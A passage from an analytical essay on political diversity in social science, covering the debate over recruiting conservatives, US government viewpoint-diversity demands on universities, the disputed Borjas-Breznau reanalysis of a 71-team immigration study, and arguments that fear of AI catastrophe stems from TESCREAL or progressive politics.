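Crawford and colleagues reply that the psychologists in all four countries leaned left on social issues, the issues most likely to affect their research. They also stress that they want more non-liberals of every kind, including moderates, libertarians and people uninterested in politics. This shows they aren't recruiting for one party, but "non-liberal" is an even vaguer label than "conservative", so nobody can predict which hypotheses a non-liberal will doubt.

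*The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019), a handbook chapter, describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that the useful kind of diversity is in the theories or methods applied to a common problem. Scientists with the same politics may or may not use the same method.

Helen Longino puts more weight on criticism. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that a scientific community needs public places for criticism, members who change their views in response to it, and shared standards for judging it. Members must also take arguments seriously whatever the status of the person making them. By this standard, a department gains nothing from a conservative who keeps quiet, while a department of liberals who attack each other's assumptions in print may be doing well. Crawford, a liberal, did what Longino asks for when he reran the study of school prayer.

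But people rarely challenge an assumption they all share, which is why Longino also wants communities to cultivate dissent. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities, has published a defence of political diversity that draws on Longino and other feminist philosophers. These philosophers argued that women may notice assumptions that male scientists miss. The same reasoning suggests that conservatives may notice assumptions that liberals miss, and anyone who accepts it for women needs a good reason to reject it for conservatives.

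In one of the 33 commentaries, the philosopher Bas van der Vossen agrees that political homogeneity is a serious problem, but says that recruiting conservatives fights one bias with another and leaves each researcher as biased as before. He would treat political activity as a conflict of interest, like a medical researcher being on a drug company's payroll, and would discourage people who study political questions from joining party campaigns, donating to candidates or advocating political goals.

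Crawford and colleagues like the idea of a less political field but do not think its members need to be politically agnostic. They are right to resist van der Vossen's rule against political activity, because a psychologist who stops donating to a party still has the opinions that led to the donation, and outsiders lose an easy way to learn about them.

The objection to party labels is therefore a good argument against recruiting people by label, but not against counting how many people fall under each one. A field in which liberals outnumber conservatives by fourteen to one has good reason to check its questionnaires for loaded wording, and people of any political view can do the checking. In the AI debate, a useful critic of a frightening forecast might be someone who doubts that AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and a list of party members would not identify that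 person.

### Balance could let in discredited views

Jennifer Cole Wright, who works in both psychology and philosophy, thinks some moral questions should be closed to debate, and asks which dissenting beliefs would count as "legitimate counterpoints". Seibt and colleagues observe that a field that wanted the world's full range of political views would have to recruit fascists and jihadists. The psychologist David Funder agrees with most of the original paper, but fears there aren't enough reasonable conservatives to recruit, because so many of the loudest are radicals who take pride in wilful ignorance.

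Crawford and colleagues reply that they never asked for quotas or for a field that mirrors the population, and that they do not want Nazis, racists or creationists in the field. They regret writing that opposing biases would "cancel out". But they "cringe" at the idea of a left-leaning field deciding which conservatives are reasonable, and ask whether it would apply the same test to far-left applicants.

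This answers the charge that they would admit anybody, but it doesn't settle who should decide whom to exclude. They rule out creationists themselves but don't trust their colleagues to rule out anyone else. Longino's shared standards offer a way around this problem, because a biology department can turn away a creationist for refusing to accept the fossil evidence without considering his politics.

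That argument works well for creationism but much less well for questions that are still disputed. For each of the ten taboo conclusions in the survey by Clark and colleagues, some psychology professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false, so whether a view counted as discredited would depend on which professors were on the hiring committee.

Shweder objects to sorting scholars by politics at all. He quotes a 1972 report from his university, Chicago, which forbade any consideration of political beliefs in academic appointments. Some of Duarte and colleagues' suggestions, such as awards for non-liberal doctoral students, would require people to declare their politics, though others, such as dropping jokes about Republicans, would not.

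Jim Everett, one of the few graduate students in the field who called himself a conservative, explains why it is hard to disclose such views. More than one professor had advised him to hide his if he wanted a successful career. The field would gain if people like him spoke up, but each of them would be safer keeping quiet. Crawford and colleagues agree, and ask the liberal majority to make disclosure safer. Still, Shweder's objection applies to any benefit that depends on declared politics, because people would have a reason to declare whichever politics qualifies them for it.

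### Governments that demand viewpoint diversity

On 11 April 2025, three United States federal agencies sent Harvard a letter that made political diversity a condition of funding, on much stricter terms than the six authors had suggested. The agencies demanded an outside audit of students, staff and leaders for viewpoint diversity. Each department had to be diverse individually, and any that failed would have to hire a "critical mass" of new professors to supply the missing views. They also told Harvard to abolish ideological litmus tests in hiring, although hiring people for their viewpoints seems to require testing what those viewpoints are.

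Harvard refused on 14 April, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants. Harvard sued, and in September a federal judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled that the government had violated the university's right to free speech. The government appealed in December. In February 2026 President Trump said he wanted $1 billion in damages from Harvard.

The administration made an offer as well as a threat. In October 2025 it sent nine universities a draft "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education", which promised signatories favourable treatment in federal funding. Signatories would have to assess the range of viewpoints among their staff and students, publish the results, and seek a broad spectrum of views in every field and department, with no single ideology dominant. Seven of the nine declined that month, starting with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.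 Vanderbilt sent comments without accepting or declining. Its chancellor, Daniel Diermeier, had helped to commission the *State of Scholarship Report* on the humanities and social sciences, but he too said that research awards should depend on merit alone.

Some of the strongest objections to government-imposed viewpoint diversity came from people who think universities need more political diversity. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had supported the 2015 paper, though his commentary also urged psychologists to reduce the influence of ideology altogether. In April 2025 he told *The New York Times* that it was "truly Orwellian" for the government to force viewpoint diversity on a university, and asked whether it would make the medical school hire homeopaths. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that has often defended conservative students and professors,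 warned that a government able to reward universities for speech it likes could later punish them for speech it dislikes.

Other academics reject the goal as well as the mandate. Lisa Siraganian's essay *Seven Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity*, published in the magazine of the American Association of University Professors, drew a reply from Horowitz and Jussim, a co-author of the 2015 paper, titled *Truth, Trust, and the Case for Viewpoint Diversity*. The argument from public trust has some force, since conservative politicians lead most of the attacks on social science, as Hibbing, Smith and Alford noted in their commentary. They thought a more balanced profession would be more widely accepted, but expected conservatives to remain deeply suspicious of it.

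A mandate would probably reduce that trust, and it would also make agreement among researchers less informative. Agreement among people with different politics is persuasive partly because nobody arranged it. If officials can inspect the mix of opinions in a department and withhold its funding, all its professors have the same reason to avoid conclusions those officials dislike. The department could then pass its audit even as its members' opinions became less independent.

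## Whether researchers' politics change what they find

Gelman and Gross had a point when they complained in 2015 that nobody had systematically tested whether politics affects the quality of research. Psychologists had run a couple of experiments on how reviewers judge other people's work, but hardly anyone had compared the results of researchers with different politics. Several groups have tried since, and the fullest attempt is now bitterly disputed.

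### Judging other people's research

Political bias is easiest to test in reviewers, because an experimenter can send them the same paper with different conclusions. Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz did this in *Publish or politic* (1975). Their manuscript compared the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building with that of other students at the same university. Some psychologists received a version in which the activists were better off, and others received an otherwise identical version in which they were worse off. According to Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when the activists were better off.

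In *Human subjects review, personal values, and the regulation of social science research* (1985), Ceci, Peters and Plotkin sent hypothetical proposals to 157 university ethics committees, whose job is to protect participants. The proposals treated participants identically and so posed the same risks, but some had politically sensitive aims. Committees were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive ones. They also approved proposals to look for discrimination against white people less often than proposals to look for discrimination against minorities.

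In the most recent of these experiments, from Norway, Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022, *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*) asked researchers to assess a fictitious study of relations between the majority population and minorities. Everyone saw the same research design, with a conclusion chosen at random. Researchers who read a conclusion with left-liberal implications thought the design was better.

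A reviewer who judges a study partly by its conclusion isn't always biased. If a study claimed that smoking prevents lung cancer, a sensible reviewer would look harder for mistakes, because so much other evidence contradicts it. This might explain some of the Norwegian results, since researchers may have had good reasons to find one conclusion more surprising. It explains the 1975 experiment less well, because the preference for the finding that activists were healthy varied with the reviewer's politics. Left-leaning psychologists are unlikely to have had much better evidence than their colleagues about the well-being of activists who occupy buildings.

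Each experiment also used only one topic, and the committees in the 1985 experiment may have feared public controversy more than they disliked the research. None followed what happened after the reviews. A paper rejected by one hostile reviewer can go to another journal, so bias in individual reviews might have little effect on what eventually gets published, or a large effect if most reviewers share it.

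### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Politics could do more damage earlier, when researchers decide how to analyse their data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022) describes an experiment by Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues that made those decisions visible. They invited teams of one to three researchers to study whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and offered co-authorship to everyone who finished.

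The organisers gave every team the same data, which consisted of answers to an international survey and figures on immigration and the economy in each country. The survey had asked people whether the government should be responsible for providing things such as health care, housing and a decent living for the unemployed. Each team first reproduced a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan, which had found that immigration had no effect on these answers, and then extended the analysis in whatever way it thought best.

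The 71 teams in the final data, with 158 members, submitted 1,253 estimates. Each one gives the change in the probability that a person supports government provision when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Many estimates were close to zero. But in a tenth of them, support fell by about 7 percentage points or more, and in another tenth it rose by 5 points or more. These would be very large effects from a change as small as immigrants going from 10% to 11% of the population.

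Beforehand, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Nearly half chose 5 or 6, the most relaxed answers. Fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke concluded in 2022 that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results. They had compared teams' attitudes to immigration while holding constant the features of the teams' statistical models. George Borjas, a Harvard economist whose own work emphasises the costs of immigration, suspected that this method would hide any bias, and he reanalysed the data with Breznau.

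His objection is a good one. A team's politics might affect its results by leading it to choose one model over another, and a comparison between teams that chose the same model would miss this. Similarly, if we compared only drivers who travelled at the same speed, being in a hurry would seem to make no difference to journey time, because drivers in a hurry save time by going faster.

Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6. Because so few researchers wanted tougher laws, they called any other team anti-immigration if even one member had chosen 1 or 2. They called the rest moderate. The figures below come from their *Supplementary Materials* (2026). A "large" estimate is in the lowest or highest tenth of all the estimates and is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

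| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Number of estimates | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Large negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average peer score | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The averages fall in the order that political bias would produce, but they are close together. The difference in the share of large negative estimates is more striking, though the anti-immigration teams' 11.9% is only about 16 of their 134 estimates.

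Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for each team's size, statistical skill, experience of the topic and academic disciplines. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and researchers usually take a gap seriously when it is at least twice its standard error. This gap is nearly three times its standard error, and it is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the teams' estimates.

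The result depends heavily on the adjustment for discipline. With no adjustments, and with each team weighted equally regardless of how many estimates it submitted, the gap is 0.05 (standard error 0.03), which is not significant. Adjusting for discipline alone doubles it to 0.10 (standard error 0.04). Borjas and Breznau argue for this adjustment because training can shape both a researcher's politics and the methods they prefer. Sociologists and economists may choose different models for reasons unrelated to immigration, so it makes sense to compare sociologists with other sociologists.

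They also looked for the decisions that produced the gap. No single choice mattered much, but a combination of five did:

- whether to merge the survey's questions about different programmes into one measure
- whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year resemble one another
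- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate from each of the 58 combinations that teams used. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. By this method, the five choices accounted for 68% of the gap. That figure is partly circular, because when only one team used a combination, the combination's average is just the average of that team's own results.

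The peer scores in the table do not have this problem. Four or five other participants graded each research design without knowing whose it was or what results it had produced. Moderate teams did best and pro-immigration teams worst, even though pro-immigration teams had the strongest statistical skills. This might mean that researchers with strong views choose worse methods. Borjas and Breznau suggest that reviewers may instead have preferred ordinary designs, even though an unusual design may be better. Ordinary designs tended to confirm the finding of no effect that every team had started with.

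It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration should want. Borjas and Breznau treat a rise in support for social programmes as the welcome answer for pro-immigration researchers. But a commenter on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state. More than half the researchers thought beforehand that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes, and this belief barely correlated with their views on immigration policy (−0.08). If the bias is real, it came from what researchers wanted to be true and had little to do with what they believed, which is possible but harder to accept without strong evidence.

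### The argument over four teams

In their comment *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced the published numbers but objected that the conclusion depended on three questionable decisions. The most important one is how Borjas and Breznau sorted teams by discipline.

Their model makes a separate adjustment for each type of team, such as teams with a lead author from a given discipline or three-person teams with a given mix. If a type contains only one team, the model can set the adjustment to whatever value fits that team's results, so the team counts toward the total but contributes nothing to the comparison between pro- and anti-immigration teams. Auspurg and Brüderl found that this had happened to four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the claim of political bias. Once they recoded the disciplines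 so that the four teams counted in the comparison, the effect of politics was no longer significant.

Their other two complaints were that the new paper constructs its outcome and weights its estimates differently from an earlier paper Breznau had written with the same data. Using the earlier methods also made the effect indistinguishable from zero.

In a blog post about their comment, Auspurg and Brüderl say they are suspicious of any link that appears only after an adjustment. This adjustment would be right only if disciplines whose members are keener on immigration produced lower estimates for some unrelated reason, hiding the effect of politics in the raw figures. The critics say that such patterns are rare and often mean the model is wrong, and that Borjas and Breznau never explained why they should expect one here. The critics also ran 84 versions of the analysis. The link was positive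 and significant in only three, the original and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false". They said that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and that nothing in the comment called for a correction. In a version of the reply dated 23 June, they added that Auspurg and Brüderl might be biased too, because the pair had published checks of more than ten studies and found problems in every one.

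The accusation does little to help their case. People who check other researchers' work usually pick studies they already doubt, so a long run of failures is less surprising than it would be for studies picked at random. The run may be a reason to read the comment with care, but it doesn't affect whether these four teams change this result. Some critics of the paper have argued the same way against Borjas. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Cite George Borjas* (2026), lists mistakes in Borjas's other papers on immigration and suggests that he published this one to make his critics look as biased as he is, but Borjas's motives don't affect the arithmetic either.

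Whether to call it a "coding error" matters less than either side implies. Sorting teams into very small categories may be defensible, but the finding is fragile either way, because it disappears when four of the 71 teams enter the comparison. Borjas and Breznau offer a partial defence in their supplement. When they adjusted only for the lead author's discipline, which involves fewer categories, the gap was still significant, at 0.068 with a standard error of 0.028. That would help them a good deal unless some of those categories also contain a single team.

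Both sides also count how many versions of the model show a significant effect, and their results differ widely. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect in 88.2% of 883 versions, using a looser standard of significance than usual. Auspurg and Brüderl found a significant effect in 3 of 84 versions. Each side decided which versions were reasonable to include, so the counts mostly reflect those decisions. Every version also uses the same 71 teams, so a chance pattern in that sample could appear in all 883.

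Very little of the disagreement is about the 2022 experiment itself. Competent researchers given the same data and question got answers ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, so there was plenty of room for politics to influence the results. Whether it did is much less certain. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 is in the predicted direction, but the data fit anything from a very slightly negative gap to one of about 0.11. That range is too wide to establish a bias or rule one out. The blog post goes too far when it suggests that the experiment inadvertently showed there was no detectable bias. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

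In Borjas and Breznau's preferred analysis, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 higher than moderate teams', and anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 lower. If that is entirely right, a field made up only of pro-immigration teams would give an average 0.027 higher than a field of moderates. That is a real distortion, but only about a fifth of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. With the actual mix of teams, the average would shift by only about 0.005, because the few anti-immigration teams differed more from the moderates, in the opposite direction. Borjas and Breznau call the effect of ideology "numerically important" in their paper, but in the magazine *City Journal* they described the average impact as small.

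They also pointed out in that article that combining the work of many teams shows the range of possible answers but doesn't remove a bias that most of the teams share. This would be true even if their result were wrong.

The experiment may also understate the effect of politics in ordinary research. The teams had little at stake, they knew the organisers would see their attitudes and results, and they did not choose the question or write the survey. The experiment could test almost none of the routes described in 2015, by which politics enters a study through its measurements, topics and portrayal of conservatives.

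### Looking at whole literatures

If a liberal field scrutinizes findings that liberals like less closely, those findings should replicate less often than others. Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, using 194 psychology papers whose studies other researchers had tried to replicate. Doctoral students in psychology, and then members of the American public, read the abstracts and rated how liberal or conservative the findings were. The raters came from across the political spectrum, and the team registered its methods in advance.

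Findings with a liberal slant were no less likely to replicate than those with a conservative slant, whatever the politics of the people who rated the slant. A paper's slant was also unrelated to how often it was cited. Findings with stronger original statistics were more likely to replicate. There was modest evidence that findings with a stronger slant in either direction replicated less well.

This counts against one of the main fears about political uniformity. Crawford and colleagues calculated in 2015 how a false but politically welcome claim could come to dominate the published evidence. Crawford also worked on the 2020 study and had good reason to look for this effect, but the study found no sign that it had happened more on the liberal side.

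However, replication tests only some kinds of bias. The questionnaire that counted optimism about natural resources as "denial" would probably give the same results every time, and replication can't show which studies researchers never thought of doing. Most psychology has little to do with politics, and the papers people choose to replicate are not a random sample, so the 194 replicated papers may include too few strongly political findings to show a moderate difference.

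Eitan, Viganola and colleagues analysed a large sample of social psychology abstracts for *Is research in social psychology politically biased?* (2018). The abstracts described conservatives more negatively than liberals and were more likely to treat conservatism as what needed explaining. This fits the charge that social psychologists see liberal views as normal and conservative ones as a puzzle. But a negative description might be accurate, and the study could not determine how often that was the case.

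The same researchers asked other scientists to predict the results. The scientists correctly predicted that conservatives would fare worse, but greatly overestimated the difference. After seeing the results, many revised their opinion of how biased the field is. People on either side of an argument about bias may therefore overestimate it if they rely on the examples they remember best.

Economists are less politically uniform than social psychologists, so economics is a better place to look for political influence in both directions. In *Political language in economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) inferred some economists' politics from campaign donations and petition signatures. They trained a program to predict those politics from phrases in the economists' academic papers, then applied it to the rest of the profession. It could often distinguish left-wing from right-wing economists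 even when they worked on the same topic. Economists' estimates of quantities that matter for policy also tended to suit their politics. For example, those who used more right-wing language produced estimates that implied a lower ideal tax rate on top incomes.

The authors' politics may have influenced their estimates, but an economist who keeps finding that high taxes discourage work may also become more right-wing as a result. The immigration experiment avoids this problem because the organisers asked about attitudes before anyone had analysed the data. But it has far fewer researchers, and its result is much more fragile. The two studies support each other a little, but neither shows how much of a typical disagreement among economists comes from politics.

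### Whether mixing outlooks helps

Even if politics affects research, a more mixed group of researchers might not do better. In the largest study of politically mixed groups, *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science. They judged editors' politics by whether they contributed more to articles on conservative or liberal subjects, and surveyed some editors to check that this matched their stated views.

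Wikipedia articles by a balanced mix of left- and right-leaning editors were of higher quality than articles by editors who leaned the same way. The difference was clearest for political articles but also appeared for articles on social issues and science. On the pages where editors discuss changes, politically mixed groups debated longer, kept more to the substance, and appealed to Wikipedia's rules more often than groups of moderates.

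This is encouraging, but the editors were not assigned to articles at random. A subject that matters to many people will attract editors from both sides, and also more effort and better sources, so the articles may be better because of the extra effort rather than the mix of politics. Wikipedia's editors also have an easier task than researchers, because they summarise published work under strict rules about citing sources, while researchers often have to interpret data with nothing to cite. The finding fits Longino's view that criticism works best when people share standards for judging it. It gives less support to the idea that adding conservatives to a psychology department would improve its research.

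Borjas and Breznau's experiment can't fill this gap because it did not compare mixed teams with uniform ones. One member could be enough to make a team count as anti-immigration, so a mixed team of one restrictionist and two moderates was classed as ideological. A post by Heterodox Academy nevertheless argues that the study gives "substantial evidence" for putting people with different viewpoints on the same research team.

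Researchers can use disagreement more directly through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would count as evidence for each side, often with a neutral referee. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was its best-known advocate. He had reported with a colleague that day-to-day happiness stops rising once people earn about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth later found that it goes on rising. The two worked through Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the resulting paper, found that happiness went on rising with income for most people but levelled off among the unhappiest fifth or so. Kahneman's earlier questions could distinguish degrees of unhappiness much better than degrees of happiness, which led him to think the levelling off applied to everyone.

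Other attempts ended with less agreement. In 2001, Mellers had refereed a collaboration between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig over a common error in judging probabilities. They ran the experiments together and still disagreed about what the results meant.

Neither of those disputes was political. *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (Ceci, Kahn and Williams, 2023) addresses one that is. The three researchers had disagreed about how much bias women face in universities, and they reviewed two decades of evidence together. They found that women did as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and had an advantage in hiring for permanent-track jobs. They also found bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries, although the pay gap was smaller than people often claim. These findings don't fully suit either campaigners against sexism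 or sceptics, which counts in the review's favour. The study of political slant and replication was also an adversarial collaboration.

These cases are promising, but they are few, and the people who volunteer for such projects are probably more open to persuasion than most. Nobody has assigned some disputes to adversarial collaboration and others to ordinary research and compared the results. Working together also doesn't necessarily make people agree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method with 22 people, about half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither group moved much towards the other. They did identify possible events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the best of these would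 be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

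## The case that fear of AI catastrophe comes from a political outlook

Many critics of the AI safety community think politics explains its fears, but they disagree about which politics. Critics on the left blame a libertarian and elitist outlook that formed among technology enthusiasts in the 1990s. Critics on the right, along with many accelerationists, blame a progressive wish to control companies and speech. These explanations can't both be true of the whole community.

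Each accusation contains separate claims about where the fear came from, who holds it now, and whether its history is a reason to reject it. Good evidence for one claim may not support the others.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The best-known accusation from the left is a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Their answer is a "bundle" of seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

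- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to turn themselves into something better than human.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, and it was libertarian.
- Singularitarianism expects self-improving AI to transform the world faster than anyone can follow.
- Cosmism hopes that our descendants, including digital minds, will spread through the universe.
- Rationalism is a community that tries to improve human reasoning. It grew up around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
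- Effective Altruism is the movement that supplies much of AI safety's money.
- Longtermism holds that influencing the far future is one of the most important moral priorities.

According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres read leading figures' writings, collected reporting on the financial links between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements kept the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ and some of their prejudices. One of their examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to spread the fear of superintelligent AI. In the 1990s he sent the Extropian mailing list an email claiming that Black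 people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 for using a slur in it, but Torres says he did not withdraw the claim.

The political part of the argument concerns the Extropians. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres calls the core of the TESCREAL bundle "a libertarian version of transhumanism" and says everything else developed from Extropianism. According to a digest of the 2024 paper by Globaia, Extropians believed that free individuals and free markets, not governments, should steer the future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians.

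Torres had introduced the acronym to general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), which explains how these ideas could affect which risks people worry about. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. If that is right and each of them counts as much as a living person, reducing the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would be worth 10<sup>34</sup> lives. The 1.3 billion people now living in poverty are very few by comparison. Torres thinks this reasoning gave rise to the field of AI safety and encourages its followers to treat racism or poverty as a distraction.

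Some evidence suggests that the outlook influenced who got attention. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people in the movement. It took points off for an IQ below 120, gave low scores to people working on poverty or climate change, and gave the highest scores to those working on AI. This was only a trial, but it shows how a movement could fill up with people who already agree about AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, makes a similar complaint about company policy, saying that harms to marginalised people are missing from the rules that decide when AI companies must act.

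### How much the history explains

The links that Gebru and Torres describe between people and organisations are mostly real and easy to check. Two left-wing futurists, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, called their reply *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, but "conspiracy" seems unfair because nobody hid these links. Hughes and Sennesh also discussed the acronym on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). However, Hughes is a transhumanist who looks for a left-wing alternative to what the podcast calls "bourgeois futurism", so transhumanism does not have to be libertarian.

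The fear that machines might escape control is also older than the bundle. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who set a machine going and cannot stop it had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Wiener refused to do military research after the Second World War and wrote to the leader of the American car workers' union to warn him about automation, so he was not a libertarian technologist. The present AI safety organisations did not invent the idea, though Gebru and Torres may be right about how those organisations began.

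Membership in the bundle is now harder to determine. In 2023 Torres defined a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. In the later essay, Torres requires belief in a "posthuman eschatology", the view that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, and says that some effective altruists would not count. This definition is better, but the accusation now covers fewer people. Someone who fears AI and doesn't want to create posthumans is not a TESCREAList, so the argument doesn't explain that person's fear.

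Gebru has used the label more freely. After the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023, she tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, according to People of Color in Tech (2023). Her evidence was that he prominently cited people like Bostrom. Those citations suggest that Bengio's concern isn't wholly independent of Bostrom's, but they don't make him a transhumanist.

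Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts in the reply *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym captures something. Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will transform the world, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. But Yudkowsky thinks that AI will probably kill everyone unless research stops, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who have different ideologies but would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

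Torres replies that the quarrel between "doomers" and accelerationists is a case of the narcissism of small differences. On this account, Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence as soon as possible, but only after researchers know how to make it share our values. That may describe Yudkowsky's hopes fairly. But the difference that Torres calls small is exactly the one that needs explaining, namely why one man fears catastrophe and the other doesn't. A worldview that they share cannot explain it. Nor can transhumanism explain it if, as Torres claims, nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. (A commenter on the essay guessed that the true figure was between 5% and 10%. Neither of them offers a survey.)

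The history counts against the fear only if the fear depends on the ideology. Brennan says it does not, because people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive within decades. A one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone in the next thirty years amounts to roughly 800 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today. Anyone who accepted those odds would want action, even without considering digital people in the distant future. Brennan concludes that the real dispute with Torres is factual. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within thirty years.

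This is mostly right, though Brennan overstates it by adding that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". For someone who puts the odds at one in a million, the far future makes a great difference. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) finds that the AI safety and AI ethics communities disagree about both values and how likely AI is to escape control. AI safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. The paper also reports the reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people calling for it believe.

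This kind of historical criticism can also be applied to the critics. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the charge that AI safety is a kind of apocalyptic religion to theological arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong, and it would be fair to apply the same standard to their evidence about Huxley.

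### Concern as progressivism in disguise

Andreessen has made the opposite accusation, in two quite different ways. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) argued that social media companies had begun by removing illegal material and ended up policing opinion, and that a narrow slice of the population, the American coastal elites, now wanted to do the same to AI. But his targets there were people worried about harmful speech. He dealt separately with those who feared extinction, calling them an apocalyptic cult, and noted that they resented the other group for taking over their subject. His comparison with religion is very close to Torres's, though their politics are almost opposite.

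Four months later, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* did not make this distinction. It listed "existential risk" with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as names for a sixty-year campaign to demoralise people about technology, and traced many of the ideas behind that campaign to communism.

In 2025, American officials combined skepticism about AI safety efforts with complaints about censorship and "woke" politics. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute in June, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In October, David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI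 adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. The quarrel began because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Neither issue is about extinction, and opposition to government surveillance is at least as libertarian as it is progressive.

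The accusation is weak as an account of where the fear of AI catastrophe came from. Some of the people most responsible for modern AI safety were Extropians who distrusted governments, and they were discussing superintelligence long before anyone argued about "woke AI". Andreessen's manifesto asserts a link with communism but does not show that any particular idea about AI came from it.

The accusation is more plausible of some people who hold the view today. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, and it included a section on equity and civil rights. A conservative who first heard of AI safety from that order could reasonably suppose that the two were linked. Dustin Moskovitz, the largest funder of effective altruism, is also a major donor to Democrats, and most effective altruists say they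 lean left.

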